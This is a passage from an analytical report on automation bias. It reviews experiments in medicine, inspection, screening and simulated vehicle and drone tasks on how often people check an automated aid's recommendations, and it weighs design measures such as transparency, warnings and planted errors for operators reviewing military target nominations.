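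The rested participants also provide the clearest sign in the series that checking declines as an aid keeps being right. The seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 75.5 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 94.9 percent for the nine who rejected it. The seven checked less as the session went on, and when the wrong diagnosis came, they opened only 61.5 percent of the necessary readings, while the other nine opened all of them.

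### Learned carelessness

Manzey and colleagues propose a feedback loop that could produce such a decline. Each correct diagnosis raises the operator's trust in the aid, so the operator puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is nearly always right, skipping checks has no bad consequences, and the operator learns that less effort is enough and reduces it further. They liken this to "learned carelessness", a concept from earlier work by Luedtke and Moebus. They also propose a second loop, in which a failure lowers trust and makes the operator check more, and expect a single failure to have a much stronger effect than a single success.

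The second loop fits the data well. One wrong diagnosis lowered trust more than several correct ones raised it, and people who had experienced one checked more afterwards. The first loop fits less well. Trust rose as the aid kept being right, but the expected fall in checking mostly did not occur. The average share of necessary readings did not fall significantly in either of the two large experiments or in the sleep experiment, and the share of relevant readings stayed level in the missed-alarm experiment. After the early failure, trust recovered but checking did not fall.

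Participants in the first large experiment stopped opening many readings, but only those they could do without. The aid was right 18 times in a row, so skipping a necessary reading had no more consequence than skipping an unnecessary one. If the lack of a penalty had caused the decline, participants should have opened fewer of both. They must instead have been guided by what they had learned about the system in training. An operator who has never learned which sources matter might not form the same habit.

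If the loop is right, people should also accept more wrong diagnoses after a longer run of success. Manzey and his co-authors expected this but did not find it. Among participants with no earlier failure, 27 percent made this error after five correct diagnoses and 14 percent did after 20. This comparison is especially useful because it counts errors whether the person failed to open a reading or opened it but failed to take it in. If people had kept clicking but attended less to the readings, the error rate should have risen even though the click log would not have shown the change.

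However, each group had only 22 people, so the results are roughly compatible with anything from a fall of 37 percentage points in the error rate to a rise of 10. A steep decline in care is therefore unlikely, but a slow one could have gone unnoticed. A rise of one percentage point for every 15 correct diagnoses would be undetectable in this experiment but would add more than 30 points after 500.

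The decline in checking among the seven rested participants gives the loop some support, but part of it follows from how they were chosen. The researchers picked them out afterwards because they had erred, and the analysis of the trend included the wrong diagnosis itself as its last point. People who miss an error are likely to have checked little at that moment. Perhaps success still makes some people careless and leaves others unaffected, so that a flat average hides a decline in a minority. This is plausible, and it would matter in practice because a few careless operators can account for most of the errors. In the missed-alarm experiment, however, the people who later erred checked less than the others from the beginning and showed no decline.

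The loop could also have reduced checking before the measurements began. In the two large experiments and the sleep experiment, the aid made no mistakes during practice, so participants had already seen it succeed. A small early drop in checking to about 92 percent, which a failure then reversed, would match the second experiment. Testing this would require comparing people who practised with a perfect aid for different lengths of time, and measuring their checking from the first diagnosis onwards.

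### Hours instead of months

Throughout the series, participants had only brief experience with the aid. The table shows how many correct diagnoses they had seen, excluding practice, before the first wrong one.

| Participants | Correct diagnoses beforehand | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Early-failure experiment, short session, no earlier failure | 5 | 27 percent |
| Missed-alarm experiment | 11 | 74 percent |
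| Comparison of three aids | 18 | 43 percent |
| Early-failure experiment, long session, no earlier failure | 20 | 14 percent |
| Sleep experiment, rested participants | 36 | 44 percent |

The error rates vary widely, but they do not consistently rise or fall with the amount of experience. Comparisons between experiments are weak evidence because the aids, faults and training differed. Better training does not readily explain the low rates in the early-failure experiment. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a 45-minute practical test, but participants in the sleep experiment passed a similar test, and almost half of the rested ones still erred. Whatever caused these differences had a larger effect than the difference between five correct diagnoses and 20.

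None of these participants had seen the aid succeed often enough for a large drop in checking to be clearly reasonable. Under the cost rule, with a loss of 100 and the other values used earlier, checking remains worthwhile until the aid has been right 78 times, more than twice as many as anyone in the series saw. An operator who gets 50 target nominations a shift would pass that number on the second day. The experiments can't show whether people who check 92 percent of the necessary evidence in their second hour still do so in their second month. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually take months or years to develop.

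Faults also came only every six or seven minutes, so participants could finish a check before the next fault, even with two side tasks. They were students who had spent hours mastering a difficult system, and Manzey and his co-authors think this made the task motivating in itself. An operator who has approved thousands of nominations may find checking much duller, although a professional may also care more about the outcome than a student paid 70 euros to take part.

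The most important difference may be that participants knew what they needed to see, so they could safely skip the unnecessary readings. An operator checking target nominations often has to learn from experience which sources are worth opening. Operators learn little about this from a long run of correct nominations, because no source ever changes the decision, and the date of a database entry would seem as unnecessary to check as a second photograph of the same roof.

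## Checking measured in medicine, inspection and screening

Doctors, factory inspectors and baggage screeners also confirm or reject what a machine has found, and in several experiments researchers recorded what they opened or looked at before deciding. As in the life-support simulation, people skip evidence when an aid is present, and they miss what the evidence shows after opening it. People working without an aid often make the second mistake too, so automation doesn't fully explain it.

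### Drug alerts and the references behind them

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports an experiment in which 120 senior medical students prescribed for simulated patients. Each scenario listed three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. Students could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference, and a log recorded what they opened and for how long. In some scenarios the software issued warnings. The experimenters told students that the warnings could be wrong and to believe the reference if the two disagreed.

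Each student worked with correct warnings, with wrong ones and with none. When the warnings were wrong, the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The false warning most closely resembles a wrong target nomination. A student who obeyed it by leaving out the safe medicine made a commission error.

| | False warnings | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Student opened the relevant reference | 111 | 51 (46 percent) |
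| Student did not open it | 116 | 96 (83 percent) |

Students therefore checked about half of the false warnings, and about a third of their commission errors came after they had opened a text that contradicted the warning. The table can't show how much checking helped, because students chose when to check, and those who checked may already have had doubts.

The 46 percent figure also shouldn't be applied to targeting. Leaving out a medicine after a warning seems cautious, so a student who read the reference and was still unsure had some reason to follow the warning. When an operator is unsure about a launcher label, the cautious choice is to reject it if accepting it leads to a strike.

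Students' checking changed more when the software missed a dangerous medicine than when it correctly warned of one. They looked up the dangerous medicine in 47 percent of scenarios without software support, in 44 percent when the software correctly warned them, and in only 15 percent when it failed to warn them. Some of this drop may be due to the false warning in the same scenario, which gave students something else to look up and perhaps convinced them that they had found the problem. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the missing and false warnings.

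Even without the software, 35 percent of those who opened the right reference still prescribed the dangerous medicine. With the faulty software, 46 percent did, but that figure is based on only 37 cases, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Radiologists working unaided also miss things in places they have searched. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that failure to search the right area explains only 24 to 36 percent of the targets people miss in mammograms.

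### How hard the evidence is to check

The students had no time limit and no competing task, yet they often skipped the check. This fits the review mentioned earlier, Lyell and Coiera (2017), *Automation bias and verification complexity*, which links automation bias in single tasks to complex verification. The review suggests that the mental load of the decision is what matters. Few of the studies it covered reported a statistical test against a control group, so the evidence for this is uneven.

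The prescribing experiment doesn't support the idea that people make more errors when checking is harder. Students obeyed 61 percent of false warnings when they had eight medicines to prescribe and 68 percent when they had three. They were about as likely to open the relevant reference in both cases, but the share of their time they spent reading fell from 34 percent with three medicines to 20 percent with eight. Based on the median time for each kind of scenario, this is very roughly a minute of reading in both cases, spread over eight medicines instead of three. Lyell and colleagues suggest that both versions may have been complex enough to cause automation bias. If so, the experiment had no easy condition for comparison.

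### Circuit boards inspected after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) studied visual inspection, which is closer to searching drone imagery. Forty-two students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The software blurred everything except a small square around the mouse pointer and recorded how much of each board a participant uncovered. About half of the students worked alone. The others believed a robot had inspected the boards first and put red marks around the defects. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks of images, but only 19 of 24 in the last.

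Students who inspected images after a robot and students who worked alone both uncovered roughly 90 percent of each image, and both sped up at the same rate, from about 19 seconds an image to 11. But those working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Cymek and her co-authors think the students working after the robot kept up the routine of moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

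Gaps in the search don't easily explain the difference. If the defects were spread evenly, a student who left a tenth of each board covered would miss, on average, about half a defect out of five, with or without the robot. But the sharp square was a fifth of the image's width, so a student could uncover an area without looking directly at all of it. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported probability of 2.9 percent suggests. That figure fits a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a test that allowed for a difference either way would give about 6 percent.

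These were omission errors. The robot never marked a sound component, so the experiment can't show whether students would have accepted a false mark. It also doesn't show that the robot made inspection worse, because the robot's marks and the students' own finds together covered about 94 of the 96 defects (98 percent), whereas students working alone found about 80 percent. Inattention made the students miss roughly one defect in a session, but they would have missed many more without the robot.

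Cymek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which participants checked the quality of chemical products that another person had already checked. Those who learned that the first inspector was nearly perfect checked less often over time and missed more defects than people working alone. The circuit-board students did not show this extra decline in searching. Uncovering the boards was most of their job, so they could drop little of it without obviously stopping work.

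### Readers of mammograms and chest X-rays

Radiologists can view less of an image and still read it more accurately. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. When the radiologists used a commercial AI system that scores suspicious regions, their gaze covered 9.5 percent of the breast instead of 11.1 percent and stayed on the lesions for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they took about as long as they did without the system. Measuring only the area they viewed would therefore have made their search look worse when it had improved.

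A narrower search is riskier when the software has missed the cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with commercial AI. The researchers chose cases on which the AI did badly. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false prompts on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI.

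Their gaze changed much less. On those cancers, the rate of fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Fixations also shortened, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The researchers' conference abstract reports this shortening for the false prompts, while *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's news report on the full paper, gives it for the missed cancers. In either case, gaze changes of a few percent can't plausibly explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Readers may have looked in different places, or looked at the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

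Readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the falsely prompted cases with the AI and 21 percent without it, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. One possible reason is that each prompt carried a suspicion score, which could be as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score might reassure readers. In one normal case, the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Two of the ten readers marked something suspicious with the AI, compared with six without it.

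The order of the rounds could also explain these changes. The AI round always came second, and readers who had become less willing to call anything suspicious would have missed more cancers and cleared more normal cases. No group read the cases twice without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of either change the order explains.

A study of chest X-rays had a different result. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 images with and without boxes around suspected lesions. The researchers placed the boxes to imitate an aid with 80 percent sensitivity (the share of lesions it marks) and 80 percent specificity (the share of normal images it leaves unmarked). Where the boxes were correct, the radiologists viewed 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took about five seconds longer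 than they did without boxes. But they always read the images with boxes first, so they may have been quicker without boxes because they had already seen the images.

The differences between the three readers are more informative.

| With boxes shown | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of the lungs viewed (correct boxes) | 85.5 percent | 52.9 percent | 73.9 percent |
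| Median reading time (correct boxes) | 14.6 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| False boxes accepted on normal images | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Correct readings when a lesion had no box | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Reader 2 looked least and followed the boxes most. With the boxes, this reader's sensitivity rose from 79 to 81 percent and specificity from 63 to 82 percent, almost matching the aid's own scores. A supervisor who saw only the overall scores would conclude that the aid had helped this reader without any drawback, and could miss that the reader was nearly copying it. Three readers are too few to establish that people who look less copy more.

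### Baggage images under time pressure

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. After a brief view of the whole bag, participants uncovered parts of it with the mouse. They had five or ten seconds for each bag. In half of the trials, a coloured dot first showed the recommendation of an automated aid that was right 85 percent of the time.

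Participants did worse with the aid than without it, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its moderate reliability. Those given five seconds detected threats less well than those given ten, and uncovered less of the bags that contained no threat. Time pressure particularly shortens searches of threat-free bags, because people can stop once they find a gun but must otherwise decide when to give up.

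The researchers analysed 45 of their 48 participants, excluding three from the five-second group who, in the second half, either gave no answers or uncovered nothing before deciding. Answering without uncovering the bag is the most important behaviour to count in a study of rubber-stamping, and excluding people who do it for failing to follow instructions makes checking look more common than it was.

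### From a test session to months of work

None of these experiments followed people through months of daily work with an aid. The six weeks in the study by Taib and colleagues were a break between two readings, and the readers' long experience was with mammograms, not with that AI. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess ask for studies of how people's use of AI changes during real-world deployment.

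Daily work would also contain far fewer cancers. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, puts the disease rate in North American screening at about 0.4 percent and notes that people miss more targets as targets become rarer (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). If an AI missed one cancer in ten, a reader at that disease rate would see a cancer the AI had missed about once in 2,500 mammograms. Seeing 14 of them, the number Taib and colleagues put into a set of 60, would take some 35,000 mammograms.

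Readers in ordinary practice would therefore see the AI fail much less often and have less reason to expect a cancer in any given image. For both reasons, they might miss an even larger share of the cancers the AI misses than the test readers did, unless responsibility for real patients makes them more careful.

### What carries over to target recognition

Screening and surveillance both involve rare errors, though the test sets mostly leave them out. A radiologist and a drone operator also both look for a small feature in a large, cluttered picture. Mammogram readers took a median of 25 seconds when the AI showed no prompts and 34 seconds when it showed four or more, so each false nomination probably takes up a drone operator's time too, even if he rejects it.

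Accepting an aid's recommendation, however, has different consequences in screening than in targeting. A reader who accepts a false prompt usually sends the patient for more tests, which can correct the mistake before treatment. Screening programmes can also find out which readings were wrong. Taib and colleagues used pathology or three years of follow-up to establish the correct answers, and a programme could pass such results back to its readers, though late. When an operator's nomination leads to a strike, there may be no second test beforehand and no clear evidence afterwards of whether the nomination was correct.

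Tumours also aren't disguised to fool the software. A smuggler may disguise a weapon, but the baggage experiment used weapons that were easy to recognise and barely overlapped other objects. The weapon was in the same quarter of the image in 70 percent of the bags that had one. When it was there, participants were faster and more accurate, and uncovered less of the bag. Searching the likely places first makes sense when nobody has chosen where to hide the target, but an enemy who learns the habit can hide a launcher somewhere else or leave a decoy where the operator expects a launcher.

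## What makes operators check more or less

An aid's designers decide how it marks a target, how easily the operator can reach the evidence, and whether it displays reasons or a confidence rating. The people running the operation decide what to ask of the operator, such as taking responsibility for errors. Researchers have tested many of these choices, mostly on students. Several of the choices changed how much people checked, but people who checked more did not always catch more errors.

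### An arrow or a picture

In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues tested three ways of cueing a target for people wearing an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view of a real room. The room contained 48 objects, each built from five coloured toy blocks, and many looked alike. On each trial, participants studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then searched for it. They chose an object by looking straight at it and pressing a button.

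The 56 participants, all psychology students, searched with each of three cues and with no cue. One cue was a green arrow that kept pointing at the suspected target as the wearer's head turned. Another was a small map of the room with a box around the target. The third was the picture of the target, which stayed in view throughout the search but did not show where the target was.

The cues were always right for half of the participants. For the other half, they were wrong on two of every 12 trials (17 percent), and the experimenters warned these participants that the cues might be unreliable. When the cues were wrong, a lookalike that differed in features such as colour and shape replaced the target. The arrow and the map led participants to the lookalike, and the correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present".

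| Correct choices | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Target in the room | 89 percent | 80 percent |
| Lookalike in its place | 13 percent | 43 percent |

Without a cue, participants were right about 65 percent of the time. The arrow was the best cue when it was right, making searches about 10 seconds faster than with no cue. When the arrow was wrong, participants correctly answered "not present" on only 13 percent of trials. They failed to choose the target on 11 percent of trials when the arrow was right, so any checking they did hardly helped them tell a right arrow from a wrong one. Participants did about as badly with a wrong map as with a wrong arrow.

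The speed of the arrow is easy to explain. Warden and colleagues use a standard model in which a person inspects objects one by one until the target turns up, which on average takes

*time* = *a* + *nT*/2

where *n* is the number of objects, *T* the time to inspect and dismiss one, and *a* the time to confirm the target and respond. With 48 objects and about 0.4 seconds for each, the inspection part takes about 10 seconds, and the arrow removes nearly all of it. The time for confirmation remains, so in principle an aid can shorten the search without discouraging the check at the end.

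Warden and colleagues conclude that people followed the most effective cue without carefully examining the object. But participants had to look at an object to select it, so those who chose the lookalike had at least looked in its direction. They may have failed to compare it with the target, or compared it with a faded memory. Participants with the picture could see the correct image throughout, even on the "wrong" trials, and nothing pointed them to the lookalike, but they still chose wrongly 57 percent of the time. Much of the arrow's failure could therefore be due to how hard the lookalikes were to reject. A condition with both the arrow and the picture would have shown whether the arrow itself discouraged comparison, but the experiment didn't include one.

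An earlier experiment that Warden and colleagues describe is a fairer test of this. In 2001, Yeh and Wickens gave soldiers a target cue that was 85 percent reliable, either as an arrow in a headset or on a hand-held display. Both displays showed a location. The headset arrow helped more when it was right and did more harm when it marked something that wasn't a target. The headset cues also made soldiers less likely to notice other, more dangerous threats that the aid had not marked.

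Which cue is better depends on how bad each type of error is. Across all trials in the block experiment, whether the cue was right or wrong, participants chose correctly about 76 percent of the time with the arrow and 74 percent with the picture. The picture is better if choosing a lookalike is more than one and a half times as bad as failing to choose a real target, but participants took about 15 seconds longer with it than with the arrow.

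### Putting the evidence within reach

Under the cost rule, operators should check more when a check takes less effort. One way to reduce the effort is to display the imagery beside the recommendation, so the operator doesn't have to look for it.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, redesigned a screen for supervising several search drones so that the video frames behind each decision appeared in the same box as the explanation. Before the redesign, they showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which drones changed their behaviour and text boxes gave the reasons. In one mission, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it. When several events happened at once, 83 percent of the students could not understand or validate them all. The redesign followed one student's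 complaint that the relevant information was scattered across the screen. They expected it to save time, but did not test this in the exercise with students, which came before the change.

The larger boxes took up space and attention, so Agrawal and Cleland-Huang displayed the full explanation only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low. Otherwise, a coloured border drew attention to the drone's status and video. This reduces clutter, but if the software mistakes the ball for a person with high confidence, the operator has to find the evidence in the video feed. Frames that the software selects are also a weaker check than the whole scene, because they may leave out evidence against its decision.

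An aid could also give more detailed ratings instead of a single overall score. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tried this in a hiring experiment (*Check the box!*, 2023). Ninety-three people, mostly students, used a simulated AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The first screen showed the ratings. Participants could click through to pages about each applicant's education, experience and personality, and the software logged which pages they opened. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' pages.

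Some participants saw one matching score for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For the first job, those with separate ratings spent longer on the first screen (181 seconds compared with 106), but they did not check the other pages more or choose better. They had more ratings to read, but all the ratings came from the software they were supposed to be checking. Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing less aggregated data to reduce automation bias, but these results do not support that recommendation.

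### Reasons and confidence ratings

Designers use "transparency" to mean showing how an aid reached its recommendation. Seeing the aid's reasoning could prompt an operator to check by revealing a weak step, but a plausible explanation could also make the operator feel no need to check.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) directly recorded how much participants checked an automated aid's advice. Participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on each mission, with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. They could verify the advice with a calculator, but were penalized for using it. Participants who saw more of the aid's reasoning used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

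Loft and colleagues consider this a benefit, because people checked less and decided faster without becoming less accurate overall. That is reasonable if the displayed reasons gave people the same help as the calculator with less effort. The result would be less desirable if the reasons made people check less without helping them find errors.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) examined this with 193 participants and a similar task in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. An aid compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, allowing for hazards such as storms. It recommended one vehicle, and participants either accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. They also judged whether the aid's information was accurate. Half of the participants saw only the aid's final scores, while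 the rest also saw which hazards it counted and how much each changed the score.

When the recommended vehicle was the right one, participants accepted it and judged the information correctly in 94 percent of missions with the fuller reasons and 88 percent without them. They also made correct decisions faster with the fuller reasons, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18. But they didn't reject more of the wrong recommendations. With the aid that was 90 percent reliable, they rejected 65 percent of them with the fuller reasons and 67 percent without.

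The form of the display may explain why the reasons helped in one case and not the other. If the aid had overlooked a storm, the storm's symbol was missing from its bar chart, and participants could notice this only by comparing the chart with the map. An explanation usually lists what the software took into account, so omissions are hard to see. For the pipe truck, a display might list the long tube and the vehicle's length as reasons for the launcher label, but the operator would still have to think to look for the missing jacks. A picture of the truck bed would be more useful because the operator could use it to test the label as well as to understand it.

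Gegoff and colleagues did not record where participants looked, so they can't tell whether people ignored the reasons or read them without understanding them. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports the same pattern from 131 students, who completed 200 missions each. With fuller reasons, the students accepted more of the correct advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice. The best-supported benefits of reasons in these vehicle tasks are therefore the time saved and better acceptance of correct advice. The main objection to giving reasons is that they can make wrong advice more persuasive.

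Letting people decide when to see the reasons doesn't seem to solve this. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants given the choice asked for the fuller display on 41 percent of missions, but their decisions were no more accurate. They asked for it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when the stakes were higher. They may have used the reasons to help with hard problems rather than to catch the aid's mistakes.

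A confidence rating could direct checking to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students saw a confidence label with each recommendation. They had learned that "highly confident" meant a 90 percent chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" 60 percent. When the label was "somewhat confident", students took longer and rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice. They became no better at telling the two apart, and the labels made no difference to overall accuracy.

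With the earlier values for a wasted drone pass, checking is worthwhile whenever a recommendation has more than a 1.25 percent chance of being wrong. Recommendations here had a 10 or 40 percent chance of being wrong, depending on their label, so by those values an operator should have checked both kinds. A confidence rating usefully reduces checking only when some recommendations are safe enough to accept unchecked.

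People can also use a rating instead of checking. In McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment, pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft, and those who saw the aid's current confidence followed less of its wrong advice. But the aid was right only 25 percent of the time when its confidence was low. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that many pilots said they disagreed with all low-confidence advice. This would have improved their scores even if they didn't examine the evidence, but they would also have rejected some correct advice.

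### Stakes, warnings and responsibility

Loft and colleagues also varied the stakes by attaching more money to some decisions than to others. When the risk was high, participants verified the aid's advice more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. This is some of the clearest evidence that a change can make people both check more and catch more errors. Participants also reported a higher workload, and those who saw less of the aid's reasoning took longer over the high-risk decisions. The money was their own, however, so higher stakes may affect operators less when someone else would suffer the loss.

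Warning people about errors takes less effort and can increase checking. In the hiring experiment, Kupfer and colleagues told one group that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15 of the most detailed pages about applicants' qualifications and personality, compared with 8 in a group that received only basic instructions. For the second job, the clearest increase was in reading transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which could not have revealed the planted errors.

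The warned participants chose no better. They selected an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the group with basic instructions selected 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. With scores this close to the maximum, a small benefit would have been hard to detect. A general warning's main weakness is that it doesn't tell people which pages matter, so they can spend the extra time on the wrong ones.

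Warned participants rated their own decisions more highly. But two of the four rating questions were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked. The higher rating therefore partly reflects the extra checking and is not independent evidence of better decisions.

Across the whole experiment, participants who opened more of the detailed pages chose more suitable applicants. Careful people may both open more pages and choose better, so this doesn't show that opening pages improved their choices. Kupfer and colleagues excluded four participants who had finished both tasks unusually fast, and Gegoff and colleagues excluded three who had often responded within a second. As in the baggage experiment, these exclusions may have removed some of the people least likely to check.

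A third group in the hiring experiment received a notice that cited European data-protection law, stated that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessments, and told them to expect questions about their reasoning afterwards. They rated their sense of responsibility at 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 in the group with basic instructions, but they did not check significantly more or choose better.

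Accountability did help in another experiment, published in 2000. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation-related errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility improves performance when people must answer for how they decide, but not when they answer only for the result. This explanation doesn't fit their own study very well, because their notice told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more convincingly, that a notice may add little because participants in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them.

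At work, the burden of accountability depends on what operators have to do. Spending two minutes on a written justification for each of 50 nominations would take an hour and 40 minutes of every shift. Operators may also look for the decision that is easiest to defend instead of the right one, and agreeing with an official aid may be easy to defend.

### Judging before seeing the label

An operator could look at the truck without the label, record what it appears to be, and only then see the aid's answer. This should help with comparison, since the word "launcher" can't influence an interpretation the operator has already made. If the operator writes "pipes" and then approves a launcher, the record would also let a reviewer see that the aid's answer changed the decision and ask why.

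The evidence for this order comes mainly from how people feel about their decisions. In a 2021 hiring study by Langer and colleagues, as Kupfer and colleagues describe it, people who examined the candidates before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions and more confident in their own ability than people who saw the ranking first. Neither result shows that examining the candidates first helps people catch more of the ranking's errors.

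The method requires operators to make a full unaided judgement of every object. If each judgement takes 20 seconds, 50 nominations take about 17 minutes. Finding the targets unaided would take far longer and defeat the aid's main purpose, so the method is better suited to identifying objects that the aid has already located. Even then, operators know that the aid probably marked any object they are asked to judge. Mixing in unmarked objects would hide this but take even more time.

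The main objection to having operators commit to an answer first is that they may cling to it when the aid is right. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were already overconfident about their own information, and committing first could make this worse. An operator could check independently, mistake a launcher for pipes, and refuse to reconsider when the aid correctly identifies it.

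### Requiring the operator to open the image

Software can require operators to open the image before they approve a nomination, so that they don't approve it without looking. If each image takes ten seconds to load and examine, this adds about eight minutes to a shift with 50 nominations. With 300 nominations, it adds 50 minutes, which gives operators a strong reason to open each image and close it immediately.

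Operators can therefore get into the habit of making a required click without comparing anything. In the two large life-support experiments, more than half of the people who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had voluntarily opened every necessary reading. In the headset experiment, participants had to look at an object to choose it, and they still chose wrongly on 87 percent of the trials with a wrong arrow. Requiring operators to open the image wouldn't prevent these failures. It would also make the log less useful, because a supervisor could no longer learn anything from who chose to open the image.

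A stricter rule could require an action that depends on what the image shows, such as marking the part of the vehicle that identifies it as a launcher. An operator who had to do this would have a better chance of noticing the pipes. But the operator would be looking for evidence that supports the label, and so may mark the end of a pipe. A better test would be to ask which visible feature would rule out the label, though this would take longer and experienced operators might eventually give the same answer every time.

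### Planted errors during work

Airport X-ray machines insert images of fake threats into pictures of passengers' bags during ordinary shifts, because people tend to miss targets that they rarely see (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). Software could similarly insert a wrong label among real nominations and tell the operator straight afterwards whether they had caught it. Operators would then keep getting evidence about their own checking even if nobody could establish what the real targets were. Planted errors might also help to maintain the habit of checking, since meeting an early failure made people check more in the life-support simulation.

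Planted errors add little checking time, because one for every 50 real nominations increases the number to check by 2 percent. They are better for practice than for grading individuals, because an operator who met one planted error per shift would need 59 shifts without a miss to show that their miss rate was probably no higher than 5 percent.

The most serious objection is that putting false nominations into a working system is dangerous. Airport software can remove a fake gun from the screen before anyone opens the bag. A military system would have to withdraw a planted nomination before it reached anyone who could act on it, even if the operator approved it. Operators may also learn what planted errors look like. If the designers always use obvious mistakes, such as a bus labelled as a tank, operators can catch every one at a glance and still miss the pipe truck.

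### A second checker

If two people each catch 70 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they should catch 91 percent, because the second person catches 70 percent of what the first misses. They catch fewer when the same errors mislead both of them. Suppose half of the errors are so obvious that everyone catches them, and each person independently catches 40 percent of the rest. Each still catches 70 percent overall, but together they catch 82 percent.

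Adding a second person may also make both people less careful. Cymek describes simulations of a chemical plant in which people working in pairs verified an automated system's decisions less often than people working alone. In one of these studies, the number of decisions checked by at least one member of a pair was not significantly higher than the number checked by a single person. Two aviation studies likewise found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did.

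The results were better when people worked one after the other without seeing each other's findings. In Cymek's first experiment, 60 participants searched for the letter E in noisy images made to resemble mammograms, uncovering the images with a mouse as in the circuit-board experiment. Those who believed they were part of a pair searched as much of each image as those working alone, and for about as long. Between them, the pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for single inspectors, and spent nearly twice as much time on each image (15.3 seconds compared with 8). The pairs also made more false alarms, averaging 3 over 320 images compared with 1.6.

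In a second experiment, the later inspector could see the marks made by the earlier one. Later inspectors searched for significantly less time, but they found about as many targets as the earlier inspectors and made fewer false alarms. In the chemical-inspection experiment mentioned earlier, however, people who followed a nearly perfect first inspector missed more defects than people working alone. Quickly confirming a mark may be safe when the marked letter is easy to identify, but riskier when the second inspector has to compare several measurements to check it.

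An operator who approves an aid's nominations is already in the later inspector's position, because the aid has searched first and the operator can see its label. A second operator who sees both the label and a colleague's approval has even more reason to assume that someone else has done the work. Hiding the first operator's answer from the second would remove part of this influence, but both would still see the label unless the software hid it too. Rank can add to the problem. In interviews that Cymek cites, health workers described skipping double checks of medicine doses under time pressure and deferring to senior colleagues.

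## What is known about checking in military targeting

No military appears to have published a log of what its reviewers opened before they approved a machine's target recommendations. Public knowledge of these reviews comes from people who did them, from officials, and from counts of targets and strikes. Reviewers can describe what they did, but they may not be typical. Officials can state what the rules require but may not know how closely people follow them. The counts are more precise, but they measure a system's output, not how carefully anyone examines it.

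### Accounts from reviewers

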